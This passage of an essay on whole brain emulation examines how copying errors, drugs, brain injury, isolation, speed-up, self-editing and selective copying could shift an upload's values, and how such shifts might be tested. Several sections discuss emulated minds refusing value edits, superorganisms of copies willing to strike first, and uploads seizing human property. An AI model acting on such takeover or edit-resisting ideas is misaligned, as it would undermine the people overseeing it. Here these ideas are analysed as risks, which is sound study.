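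A team short of data might also use parts of someone else's scan. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that all emulations could use a spinal cord scanned from a single donor, and that an upload might learn to walk with it after some months of something like physiotherapy. A generic hypothalamus would save even more work and give every upload drives within the normal human range, but it would fail the standard of continuity because those drives would be somebody else's. An upload can adjust its walk to an unfamiliar spinal cord and still want to go to the same places. If Ruth's father had to adjust to a stranger's hypothalamus, he might gradually stop wanting to visit her.

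## Which errors in a copied brain would change character?

Nobody has run a faulty copy of a human brain, but some of the changes that diseases, injuries and treatments cause in living brains resemble mistakes that modellers might make. A pill can change what someone wants without killing any cells. Surgeons can remove a large part of a brain and leave a person whose character is still recognisable to their family.

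### Drugs that imitate dopamine

Parkinson's disease kills cells that make dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act directly on dopamine's receptors. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) describes Ms. A, a conscientious woman with no history of heavy gambling, who began taking the agonist pramipexole after she was diagnosed at 51. Within about six months, her occasional trips to the casino became longer and more frequent. Over the next two years, as her dose rose, she gambled away $1 million, some of it from the family business. She knew this was harmful but couldn't stop. When she stopped taking the drug, the urge faded and she felt like herself again within 10 to 14 days.

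Ms. A kept her memories and her opinion of gambling. The drug probably changed how strongly her brain responded to rewards. Untreated Parkinson's patients learn poorly from rewards but normally from punishments, and dopamine agonists reverse this pattern.

In the DOMINION study, researchers interviewed 3,090 patients on Parkinson's medication in the United States and Canada and found compulsive gambling in 5.0% and compulsive buying in 5.7%. Impulse-control disorders, which also include compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating, affected 17.1% of patients taking a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. These figures are for a single point in time, and the risk over several years is higher. In a French study reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 52% of the 260 patients who took an agonist and had no such disorder at the start later developed one.

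The disease does not seem to be the cause, because two studies found no more of these problems in untreated patients than in healthy people. The drugs also have this effect in other illnesses. Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders*, pooled studies of people with pituitary tumours and found that those taking agonists had 2.4 times the odds of an impulse-control disorder. This evidence is weaker because every study relied on patients' own reports and the increases in gambling and shopping could have been due to chance. But Wolfschlag, Espa and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Dopaminergic Medication on Impulse Control and Compulsive Behaviour*, note that even healthy laboratory animals can become impulsive or compulsive on these drugs.

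Most patients in the DOMINION study who took a dopamine agonist had no impulse-control disorder when researchers interviewed them. The risk is higher for people with impulsive temperaments or a personal or family history of gambling or alcohol problems. The same modelling error might therefore turn one upload into a gambler and leave another much as before. An error in the opposite direction could make an upload apathetic. In one study, patients who stopped taking agonists after brain surgery had fewer impulse-control problems but became more apathetic.

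### Electrodes deep in the brain

The surgery in that study was deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that deliver ongoing electrical pulses. For Parkinson's they usually aim at the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement and lies close to circuits for emotion and motivation. In *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) found little evidence that it alters personality traits, although most of the studies they reviewed were small and only one was a randomised trial. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 patients named the characteristics they most feared losing, and both they and their partners thought these had become stronger after the operation.

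Relatives do not always agree with patients, however. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, questioned 17 patients and a close relative of each. Fourteen of the relatives thought the patient had become more neurotic. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable. The study had no comparison group, and Parkinson's would have progressed in the meantime, so the stimulation may not have caused these changes. When researchers tested 40 other patients before surgery and three months after it, relatives reported that the patients showed less forethought afterwards.

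The clearest harm from deep brain stimulation depends on where the current goes. According to *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, about 4% of patients develop hypomania, a state of raised mood and energy that can make them overfamiliar and reckless. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* links manic episodes mainly to electrodes in the lower inner part of the nucleus. Doctors can often end an episode by reducing the current or switching to a contact slightly higher on the same electrode. So a position error of a few millimetres can affect character more than whether the current is present.

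### Losing concern for others

The behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia destroys tissue at the front of the brain. About 76% of patients become disinhibited early on and about 84% become apathetic, according to *Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia*. They lose empathy and break social rules they had followed all their lives, while their memory stays relatively intact.

*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of criminal behaviour in brain disease. On average, 52.8% of people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia had committed an act counted as criminal, compared with 12.3% of people with Alzheimer's. The definition was broad, covering traffic offences and urinating in public as well as theft and violence, and only 339 of the patients had the behavioural form, but the gap is large. A Swedish study of patients whose diagnoses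 were confirmed by autopsy also found that those with frontotemporal dementia were more likely to offend, and to do so repeatedly, than those with Alzheimer's.

Dementia spreads, so it is hard to tell which damage causes which change. Injuries to one place are more informative. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, compared 25 people who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with 15 whose damage lay elsewhere and 40 with none. This area sits low behind the forehead, near the midline, and helps weigh benefits against drawbacks. On each trial, participants could rest for a small reward or squeeze a handle for a larger one. The money went to them on half the trials and to a stranger on the rest.

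People with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as everyone else. For the stranger, they earned 27% less than healthy people and 24% less than people with damage elsewhere. They could still work for a reward, but they were less motivated when the reward went to someone else. The exact location of the damage again mattered. Damage on the inner surface of the area made people less helpful, while damage a little further out made them more helpful than patients with injuries elsewhere.

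### What families count as losing someone

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked 248 people, mostly the patients' spouses, whether a patient with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly paralyses the body, still seemed to be the same person. The three groups of patients had about equal trouble with daily life. Relatives rated how much the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia.

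The researchers then estimated how much each kind of change contributed when the others stayed constant. Each additional standard deviation of change in moral traits, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, was associated with a 0.73 standard deviation increase in perceived loss of identity. Language problems had a small effect of 0.15. Depression, memory loss and changes in traits with little moral content, such as humour and creativity, had no measurable effect. If the upload of Ruth's father forgot every holiday they had taken together, she might still feel that she was talking to her father, but it would probably seem like a stranger if it remembered the holidays and didn't care about her.

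These estimates have weaknesses. The same relative judged both the moral change and the loss of identity, and a wife who already feels that her husband is a stranger may be quicker to call him disloyal. Among the 114 Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was 0.28, which was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real effect. The study also measures relatives' perceptions, which are only one test of whether a person's values have survived.

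### Large damage that spares character

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study of 71 such children, on average about seven years old at surgery, whose cognitive performance changed little. In another series, 64% of 44 patients had stable cognition afterwards. Doctors who performed similar operations report that children's social functioning improved once the seizures stopped.

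None of these studies measured character, so they can't show that it survived intact. A young brain can also reorganise itself in ways an adult brain cannot. Still, a child who has lost half the cortex can learn, talk and get on with other people. The operation leaves the brainstem in place, so the child also keeps many of the circuits that help produce drives.

Amnesia provides more direct evidence. In 1953, a surgeon trying to cure Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including most of the hippocampus. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he remained courteous and kept the same values (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*). People with amnesia can also judge their own traits accurately without remembering events that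 illustrate them.

One exception is a man known as K.C., whose motorcycle accident destroyed his memory for events and changed him from an outgoing thrill-seeker into someone polite but reserved. His widespread injuries included damage to the amygdala, which is important for fear, so the amnesia may not explain the change. But even damage confined to the hippocampus seems to affect moral choices somewhat. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with such damage were less willing than other people to approve of harming one person to save several. Ventromedial damage has the opposite effect.

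### Random and consistent errors

The amount of damage is evidently a poor guide to how much someone's character will change, so the usual measure of a copy's accuracy, its overall error rate, is misleading. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and an error rate of 0.1% would mean 100 billion wrong ones. Spread evenly, that is only about one for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but the same number of errors concentrated in the midbrain could ruin every dopamine cell there.

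Random errors tend to cancel when a signal depends on many cells:

error in the average ≈ error in each cell ÷ √(number of cells)

The midbrain has roughly half a million dopamine neurons. If a model made each one too strong or too weak at random, typically by 20%, their average output would be wrong by only about 0.03%. If it made every neuron 5% too strong, the average would also be 5% too strong, an error nearly 180 times as large.

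Learning can then turn a consistent error into a different preference. Imagine a game that pays a dollar 47% of the time and costs a dollar 53% of the time, for an average loss of 6 cents. A simple learner keeps an estimate of what a play is worth, raising it when the result is better than expected and lowering it when the result is worse. With equal weight on both, the estimate settles at about −6 cents. Now suppose that a fault makes every upward correction 10% larger and every downward one 10% smaller. The estimate settles at

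(0.47 × 1.1 − 0.53 × 0.9) ÷ (0.47 × 1.1 + 0.53 × 0.9) ≈ +0.04

The learner now expects to gain 4 cents a play from a game that loses 6, so it has a reason to keep playing. If the faults had varied at random among thousands of cells that learned together, the estimate would have stayed close to a loss of 6 cents. Real gambling is more complicated, since Ms. A knew she was losing. But her drug, like the fault in the learner, acted in the same way on a whole class of receptors.

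No patient has ever had small random errors scattered through the entire brain, so the claim that such errors would average out rests mostly on arithmetic. Averaging also has limits, because a particular memory might depend on so few synapses that random errors could erase it, and enough random damage would harm anyone.

Copying errors are also unlikely to be purely random. Software that traces neurons loses thin fibres more often than thick ones, so it would do the most damage to cell types with thin fibres. A mistake about which transmitter a cell releases affects all of that cell's synapses, as Minnick and colleagues suspected had happened in their fly model. If modellers guessed the strength of a receptor they had no measurements of, the guess would be wrong in the same direction everywhere they used it. Two scans with the same 0.1% error rate could therefore produce two uploads, only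 one of which the family accepts.

### Do small errors build up or get corrected?

Some people who discuss brain emulation doubt that a copy could stay subtly wrong for long. They think that if a model gets each interaction between neurons slightly wrong, the errors will compound, and within seconds or minutes the copy will obviously not behave like a human. If the model is good enough, they expect the brain's own feedback to suppress the errors, just as it keeps a living person's thoughts fairly stable despite tiredness and noise. A copy could stay subtly wrong only if its errors accumulated very slowly, which they consider unlikely.

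Others fear that intermediate case, in which the copied mind is calm and coherent but has slightly different motives. They point out that brain injuries can transform someone's character without impairing their intelligence.

Feedback reduces both kinds of error, but it corrects random errors much better than errors that always push in the same direction. Suppose a quantity in the brain gets a random push of about one unit at every step. Without feedback, it will typically be about 100 units off after 10,000 steps. If feedback removes a tenth of the deviation at each step, the quantity stays within a few units of its correct value. If every one-unit push went in the same direction, the quantity would end up 10,000 units off without feedback and settle at 10 units off with it.

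The fault might be in the feedback mechanism itself. A thermostat corrects for open windows and cold nights, but if its thermometer reads two degrees too low, it will keep the house two degrees too warm all winter. A brain could likewise hold its dopamine response steady at the wrong level.

The dopamine patients show that such a state is possible in a living brain. Ms. A could still arrange loans and hold a conversation. In one study of agonist users who developed a disorder, half the cases began more than 23 months after the first dose. Their brains had plenty of time to adapt, but adaptation didn't protect them. An upload with a similar fault might behave normally for its first year.

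Defenders of the optimistic view reply that a drug works through the brain's ordinary machinery, whereas a flaw in an emulation could distort the rules by which every neuron operates. This is a fair point about errors in the basic equations, which would probably cause something conspicuous, such as a seizure or silence. But many errors would be wrong values for properties such as receptor strength, which is close to what a drug changes. Both conspicuous and subtle failures therefore seem likely, and trial and error would mostly remove the conspicuous ones.

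### Why two exact copies would diverge

Even perfectly copied uploads would diverge in ordinary use. Two runs of the same model would match if the computers, inputs and simulated noise were all identical, but in practice one copy might hear a word a thousandth of a second later than the other. A few neurons would then fire at different times, which would affect the neurons they connect to, and so on. If the difference started at one part in a billion of the neural activity and doubled every hundredth of a second, it would be as large as the activity itself after 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds.

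The original person would also diverge if the same day could be run twice, so this divergence is not a copying fault. Character is how someone tends to respond across many situations. Similarly, two runs of a climate model may differ on whether it rains in Oslo on a given day in March, but both will show that Oslo is colder than Rome.

Suppose a team made two flawless uploads of Ruth's father. When she called, one might be thinking about the garden and the other about lunch. They would use different words and tell her different stories, and after a few minutes their neurons would no longer be firing in step, but both would be glad she had called. Over time, their different experiences might also change them in different ways, as they would any living person.

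A faulty upload, like a faithful one, would differ from the original at every moment, so the team could not find the fault by comparing neurons spike by spike. They would have to compare averages. If the warmth of his replies normally varied by about 20% from one call to the next, they would need roughly 130 calls with each version to detect a consistent 5% difference.

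## What would life as an upload do to an accurate copy?

Suppose the scan and the model are both perfect, so the upload of Ruth's father wakes up with every loyalty he had. It may have little company and no body, or an unfamiliar one. Whoever controls the computer may run it fast, alter it or make thousands of copies. Nobody has lived like that, but hospital patients, prisoners and people stationed in Antarctica have lived through parts of it. Their experience gives some idea of what would change an upload's values.

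### Does love need a body?

Some critics of uploading argue that love depends on having a living body. People need comfort, die easily and rely on others who are just as fragile, so caring for each other is useful to them. The critics think a digital copy of the same brain would soon have other concerns, such as getting better hardware. Defenders answer that people with quadriplegia can love, even though they can neither move nor feel most of their bodies.

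The critics may have explained why love evolved, but not what sustains it in a particular person. A rich man needs his children's help less than a poor man does, but he doesn't usually love them less. However, a long-standing theory would make the body matter more directly. William James, a nineteenth-century psychologist, proposed that an emotion is the perception of bodily changes, so we feel afraid because we notice our heart pounding. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that this doesn't explain why some events make the heart pound and others don't. The brain must already have judged the event to be dangerous.

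If James was right, people with high spinal injuries should have weaker feelings, because the injury cuts off signals from most of the body. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), Hohmann interviewed 25 injured men and found roughly that. All five men with neck injuries reported less fear. One of them had dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he couldn't easily reach it, and was surprised not to feel afraid. Most of the 25 also reported less anger and sexual excitement. But 23 had become more sentimental, and choked up at goodbyes or sad films. One man with a neck injury said sex now meant something to him only if he cared about the woman.

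Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, repeated the study with 37 patients and found no general loss of emotion. The patients rated changes in five emotions on 20 scales, and the average change was towards stronger emotion on 18 of them. Among the 14 patients with neck injuries, the same was true on 16 scales. Some patients could recall comparable frights from before and after their injury. This group as a whole reported that the mental side of fear had grown stronger, though those injured higher on the spinal cord reported fewer bodily sensations of fear than before.

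Both methods have problems. Hohmann's subjects had to remember how they felt a median of 11 years earlier, and Hohmann, who was also paraplegic, expected to find a decline. But some of the same men had told an earlier, able-bodied interviewer that little had changed, because they didn't want to seem odd, and Bermond and colleagues' patients may also have hidden changes for that reason. Still, both studies found that people were more easily moved after their injuries than before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tenderness fades when the brain receives fewer signals from the body.

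Being easily moved is different from caring about others, and the evidence on empathy is weaker. *Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019) compared how 20 patients and 20 similar healthy adults responded to photographs of people. The patients felt as much for the people in the pictures as the healthy group did, though some responses were weaker in patients injured longer ago. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 patients scored 16.7 for concern about others, compared with 20.4 for healthy people. All 15 had chronic pain, and those who found it most unpleasant were the least concerned about others. With samples this small, either result could be chance, but I suspect that the pain did more harm than the loss of signals from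 the body, since the patients in the 2019 study had lost signals too.

Hunger can also crowd out other concerns. In 1944 and 1945, 36 conscientious objectors in Minnesota volunteered to live on about half their normal food for six months. They were unusually idealistic, but many lost interest in politics, sex and their friends, and some began collecting cookbooks. They mostly recovered once they could eat freely.

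A spinal injury is also a much smaller loss than having no body. *Rebuilding Body–Brain Interaction from the Vagal Network in Spinal Cord Injuries* describes patients who lose sensation from their limbs but from only some of their organs. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so it still connects the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem, and hormones still reach the brain through the blood. These patients also keep breathing, which may affect how long an emotion lasts. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* links the rhythm of breathing in mice to how long they stay frozen with fear, but not to whether they freeze.

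The brain can respond to the absence of a hormone as well as to its presence. Fat cells release leptin, and the hypothalamus responds to a lack of it as it would to starvation. The few people born unable to make leptin are ravenous from infancy, and leptin injections reduce their appetite to normal. An upload with an accurate copy of the hypothalamus but no simulated fat would therefore be desperately hungry all the time. People with quadriplegia can still love without most of the nerve signals from their bodies, but an upload would still need simulated blood with the right chemicals in it.

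### Isolation

The designers of an upload might isolate it by accident, or deliberately until they knew it was safe. In the 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie in a lit cubicle wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. Most gave up within a few days, and many saw things that weren't there. They could also ask to hear recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy were real. The talks changed their opinions more than they changed the opinions of students who heard them in normal conditions, and some of the isolated students later said they were afraid of ghosts. A bored mind seems easier to persuade, so whoever controlled an isolated upload's only source of conversation might be able to change its beliefs.

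Solitary confinement lasts longer. When the psychologist Craig Haney interviewed 100 prisoners in isolation at Pelican Bay in California, more than four in five described withdrawing from people, and a similar share described irrational anger. But prisons tend to isolate men who were already angry or ill. In a study that followed about 250 Colorado prisoners for a year, those in solitary did not on average deteriorate more than the others. Critics replied that some of the comparison group had also spent time in isolation.

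People who choose isolation and share it with others cope much better. Antarctic crews often sleep badly and quarrel over the winter, but US Navy men who had wintered there later needed hospital treatment less often than men who had qualified for the posting and gone elsewhere. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. One reported symptoms of depression in most weeks, while two had no apparent trouble. Astronauts' values may even change in ways most people would welcome. Peter Suedfeld and colleagues analysed memoirs and interviews and found that astronauts expressed more concern for humanity as a whole, and for spiritual matters, after being in space. But space agencies choose astronauts for their stability, and astronauts know when they are going home.

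Locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed, is closer to an upload that can communicate only through a narrow channel. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites a survey of 65 locked-in people in which 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they thought important, and 58% would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that patients' quality of life is generally better than carers and relatives assume. The survey didn't measure values, and the unhappiest patients may not have answered. But most respondents evidently still had relationships they cared about, so a narrow channel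 may be enough to maintain these if the upload has someone to communicate with.

### Speed

A computer could run an upload faster than a living brain runs. At 100 times human speed, the upload would experience a century in one calendar year. If a friend took an hour to reply to a message, the upload would wait what felt like just over four days. Ruth rings every Sunday, so nearly two subjective years would pass between calls. During a call, the upload would take almost seven subjective minutes to hear a sentence that she says in four seconds, unless it slowed down. If Ruth's father was 65 when the team scanned him, then within seven months the upload would be subjectively older than any human has ever been.

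The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines a whole society of uploads, most of which run about 1,000 times faster than people. They can have company, but only from minds of about the same speed that are fairly close by. A conversation in virtual reality feels natural if signals can travel there and back within about a tenth of a subjective second. For a thousandfold speed-up,

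greatest distance = 300,000 km per second × 0.1 second ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 15 km

which is Hanson's figure. At 100 times human speed it would be 150 km. A fast upload could therefore have a full social life while losing touch with everyone it knew before. Its approval and disapproval would come from other fast uploads, much as an enhanced teenager's might come from a few enhanced friends, and it would have centuries to absorb their norms.

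Hanson also expects minds to become inflexible with experience and to stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries, which would take only a few calendar years at 100 times human speed. No human has lived that long, so there is no direct evidence of what such a life would do to a mind.

### Growing apart from the original

The AI researcher Cole Wyeth thinks most uploads would care at least a little about the people they came from, and some would be almost perfectly loyal. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth accepts that running an upload 10,000 times faster than everything else might drive it insane, but expects any competent plan to avoid this. Wyeth is less confident about the long term. After a single scan, an upload would tend to drift away from its original, and it would have to keep studying the original just to understand what that person wanted.

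People change a good deal even over an ordinary life. Scottish researchers compared teachers' ratings of the personalities of 174 fourteen-year-olds with ratings of the same people at 77, and found hardly any relationship. This exaggerates how much an adult would change, because the study began in adolescence and different people did the rating at each age. But an upload running at 100 times human speed would live through those 63 years in under eight months.

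We can estimate the drift for an adult by assuming that people's values correlate at 0.9 with their own values ten years earlier, and that each decade's changes are independent. After a subjective century the correlation would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A fast upload would live through that century in one calendar year, over which the living father's own correlation would be about 0.99. This calculation probably overstates the drift, because a person's temperament and drives keep pulling their values back. It also doesn't cover the values that nearly everyone shares. The upload could come to disagree with the father about religion, money and how to spend a Sunday while still rating kindness well above power.

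Wyeth argues that such changes may not be bad, since people usually endorse the way their values change. One reader replied that this is mostly a tautology, because the person endorsing the change already has the new values. The reader added that hundreds of years of drift might produce someone they would find horrifying. Jordi Quoidbach and colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people about changes in their personality, values and tastes, and the results support part of the objection. At every age, people expected to change less in the next decade than slightly older people reported having changed in the last one. Someone who agrees to let their upload run for a century is therefore likely to underestimate how different it will become.

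### Editing a tuned mind

Unlike a living person's drives, an upload's would be numbers in a computer that the upload or its owner could change. Yudkowsky, who now hopes for more intelligent humans, warned in 2009 that this would be extremely dangerous. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. If engineers enlarge the frontal cortex, for example, its signals may overpower those from unchanged regions. Each alteration, even if it works, takes the brain further from the conditions in which its parts evolved. The upload might not notice its goals shifting gradually, and some forms of madness might take years to appear.

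Yudkowsky's example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children with the condition are extremely sociable, talk fluently and lack the normal fear of strangers, but many never learn to do simple arithmetic. On one account, this is because their frontal cortex is close to normal size in an otherwise small brain, so social signals override other signals too often. The fluency might instead come from practice, since these children are best at talking and so may do more of it. That would not explain their lack of fear.

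Ms. A, who gambled away $1 million while taking a drug meant to help her move, is a clearer case of a useful change having an unwanted effect. Milder drugs can also change more than they were prescribed to change, though some of these changes are welcome. In a 2009 trial, depressed patients taking paroxetine became less neurotic and more outgoing than patients whose depression had lifted just as much on a placebo. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of citalopram, another antidepressant, made healthy volunteers less willing to approve of harming one person to save several.

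The brain adapts to many disturbances, and Yudkowsky's argument applies much less to running a whole brain faster, because every part speeds up equally. Hanson thinks brains are too complex for engineers to make more than a limited set of tweaks, so uploads would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. He thinks weaker inclinations towards art, sex or parenting are more likely, and a weaker inclination towards parenting might still worry Ruth.

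Some uploads would choose to alter themselves. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues for emulation but expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward systems, and warns that a mind without fixed drives may become nihilistic. An ordinary father who feels guilty about neglecting his daughter can ring her, but an uploaded one might also be able to turn down the guilt.

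### When the most useful copies multiply

A society's values can change even if no individual's do. Between 1850 and 1920, about a quarter of Scandinavians emigrated, mostly to America. The economist Anne Sofie Beck Knudsen found that people with unusual first names, which she used as a sign of an individualist upbringing, were more likely to go. Their departure left their home districts more conformist.

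Copying could have the same effect much faster. Suppose that 1% of uploads would never interrupt their work for a family call, and that each week employers increase the number of these by 10% more than the rest. After *n* weeks,

ratio of uninterrupted workers to others = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

They would be half the population after about 48 weeks and 99% of it after about 96. Every upload would still have exactly the values it started with, so each would meet the standard of continuity. Each would also be within the normal human range, since some living people never take family calls at work. But the society would have lost something most people value.

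In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman explains why employers would copy so selectively. They could save an upload when it was fresh, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy before it got tired. They could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, use the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Both methods work better with uploads that accept deletion for the good of the group. As copying drove wages down to the cost of computer time, even a modest advantage would let these groups, which Shulman calls superorganisms, outbid everyone else.

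The second method could also push values outside the normal range. Suppose that training makes 1,000 copies of Ruth's father differ slightly in obedience, with an SD one-tenth of that among living people. The most obedient copy would be about 3.2 of those smaller SDs above the average, or 0.32 ordinary SDs. If employers copied the most obedient one each time over ten rounds, and the differences lasted, the final copy would be about 3.2 ordinary SDs more obedient than the man they scanned. Each round of training creates new variation, whereas embryo selection can use only the variation that the two parents carry.

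Shulman warns that competition could produce emulations with "quite inhuman values". For example, if striking first in a war would destroy the enemy, but the enemy's retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers, ordinary people would find that prospect terrible. To a superorganism of emulations, replacing 90% of its members would be no worse than a normal day's deletions.

Hanson disagrees about how far this would go. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that shared values are hard to maintain, because copies that adapt to different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned. He thinks contracts and property rights would achieve most of the same cooperation, and that a copy could agree to the terms of its life before it was made. He still expects strong selection in who gets copied. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to copies of about 1,000 people, who tend to be hard-working, agreeable,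 calm, married and religious. Their culture values honour, order and hierarchy more than ours does.

Writing for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan suggests that employers could go further and copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He adds that a fast society could pass through many generations in a calendar year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that at least one of 100 generations would do so is about 40%. Caplan nevertheless thinks that real uploads would pose no serious threat, because employers would select them so heavily for docility. That might keep living people safe, but extreme docility is not what people hoped to preserve, and docile uploads would behave only as well as the people giving them orders.

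### Could uploads live ordinary lives?

A team could avoid all of these conditions by giving its uploads simulated bodies, friends and families, and running them at ordinary speed. Hanson expects virtual worlds to be beautiful and very comfortable. The evidence from injured and locked-in people suggests that even a crude body might be enough, as long as the upload has company and isn't in pain.

An upload kept at ordinary speed would lose one of the main ways it could be more capable than the person it came from. Copying could partly make up for this. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so 100 copies at ordinary speed would cost about as much as one running 100 times faster. The copies could do as much work on any problem they could divide up, and none would have to live through a century in a year. But they would not help with a problem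 that takes one mind fifty years of thought, and if the original was a father, all 100 copies would hope to hear from the same daughter.

Uploads could also refuse edits if they had the power to, but whoever owns the computer could overrule them. Some of Wyeth's readers fear that people would run uploads on private servers and do whatever they liked to them. A group that respected uploads' refusals might lose out to one that didn't. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon says that emulation is "not a stable resting point". Wyeth replies that regulators could ban reckless modifications, or that most companies could adopt reasonable standards and eventually control most of the resources.

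Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, wants laws that either forbid copying, speeding up and upgrading uploads or attach strict conditions to doing so. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley argues that only a trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload could enforce these laws. Many people proposed uploading as a way to avoid building such an AI, and if Dearnaley is right, it can't serve that purpose. Weaker enforcement might be enough if uploads stayed close to human ability and ran on a few computers that inspectors could visit. Without any enforcement, an upload that refused to have its values edited would keep them, but its owner could switch it off and run a copy that had agreed to the edit.

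## How would a loss of values be noticed, and could it be undone?

An upload with a fault in its drives might still greet Ruth politely and repeat her father's opinions. An enhanced child who cared less about other people might be just as hard to spot. The upload is easier to check in one respect, because it can take tests on the day it first runs.

### Testing an upload

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose putting each upload through many tests. Some check the model's neural activity, such as how often its neurons fire and how closely they fire together. Others are psychological tests of memory, planning, language, movement and social understanding, and questions about the person's past. The aim is to match the original, so the upload of a dyslexic man should still be dyslexic.

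Engineers could use the results to decide where to save money. A simulation advances in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computing. If the steps are too long, neurons start firing in sync when they shouldn't. Engineers can also store numbers less precisely. Storing one number for each of 100 trillion synapses takes 800 terabytes at the usual 64 bits and 100 terabytes at 8 bits. Linssen and Koene expect people to choose different compromises, and they imagine companies selling uploads of different quality and competing to provide the highest fidelity at the lowest cost.

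That competition could be bad for anything the tests measure poorly. Linssen and Koene describe tests of memory, language and attention at some length, but mention prosocial behaviour in only one sentence. A company that could simplify the hypothalamus without lowering any score would have good reason to do so. Linssen and Koene accept that even a comprehensive battery of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient".

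They suggest giving the first tests immediately after uploading, because leaving a body behind could change someone's personality and goals, and later tests would pick up those changes along with any copying faults. But an upload whose warmth towards Ruth was going to fade over several months would still pass on the first day, so the team would have to keep testing. It could also start the same saved upload in several simulated settings. If the warmth faded in all of them, a copying fault would probably be the cause.

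### How closely should a copy agree with the original?

People sometimes give different answers when asked the same moral question twice. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six stories in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked what the decision-maker should do. When they repeated the questions roughly a week later, 14% of the answers had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult.

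Even a flawless upload would therefore sometimes contradict the original. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that a person's consistency with themselves sets the ceiling for any copy. A fair test would have Ruth's father answer the same questions twice, some weeks apart, and then have the upload answer them after a similar gap:

score = agreement between upload and original ÷ agreement of the original with himself

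A score near 1 would be the best anyone could expect. The scan destroys the brain, so the father would have to complete his part before he died.

A good overall score could still hide an important change. Suppose the father answers 200 yes-or-no questions twice and gives the same answer to 86% of them. Because answers vary by chance, the team couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than about seven percentage points. If five of the questions were about his family and the upload reversed its answer to every one, agreement would fall by less than two points. The team would need to ask many questions about whatever mattered most to him and score them separately.

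A test for lost values would also have to record people's reasons for their choices. Keswani and colleagues found that some people seemed to simplify how they made decisions over time, while others were merely erratic. They argue that a change of mind should count if it comes from reflection but not if it comes from tiredness, and a list of choices doesn't show what caused the change.

### Matching someone's answers without copying their brain

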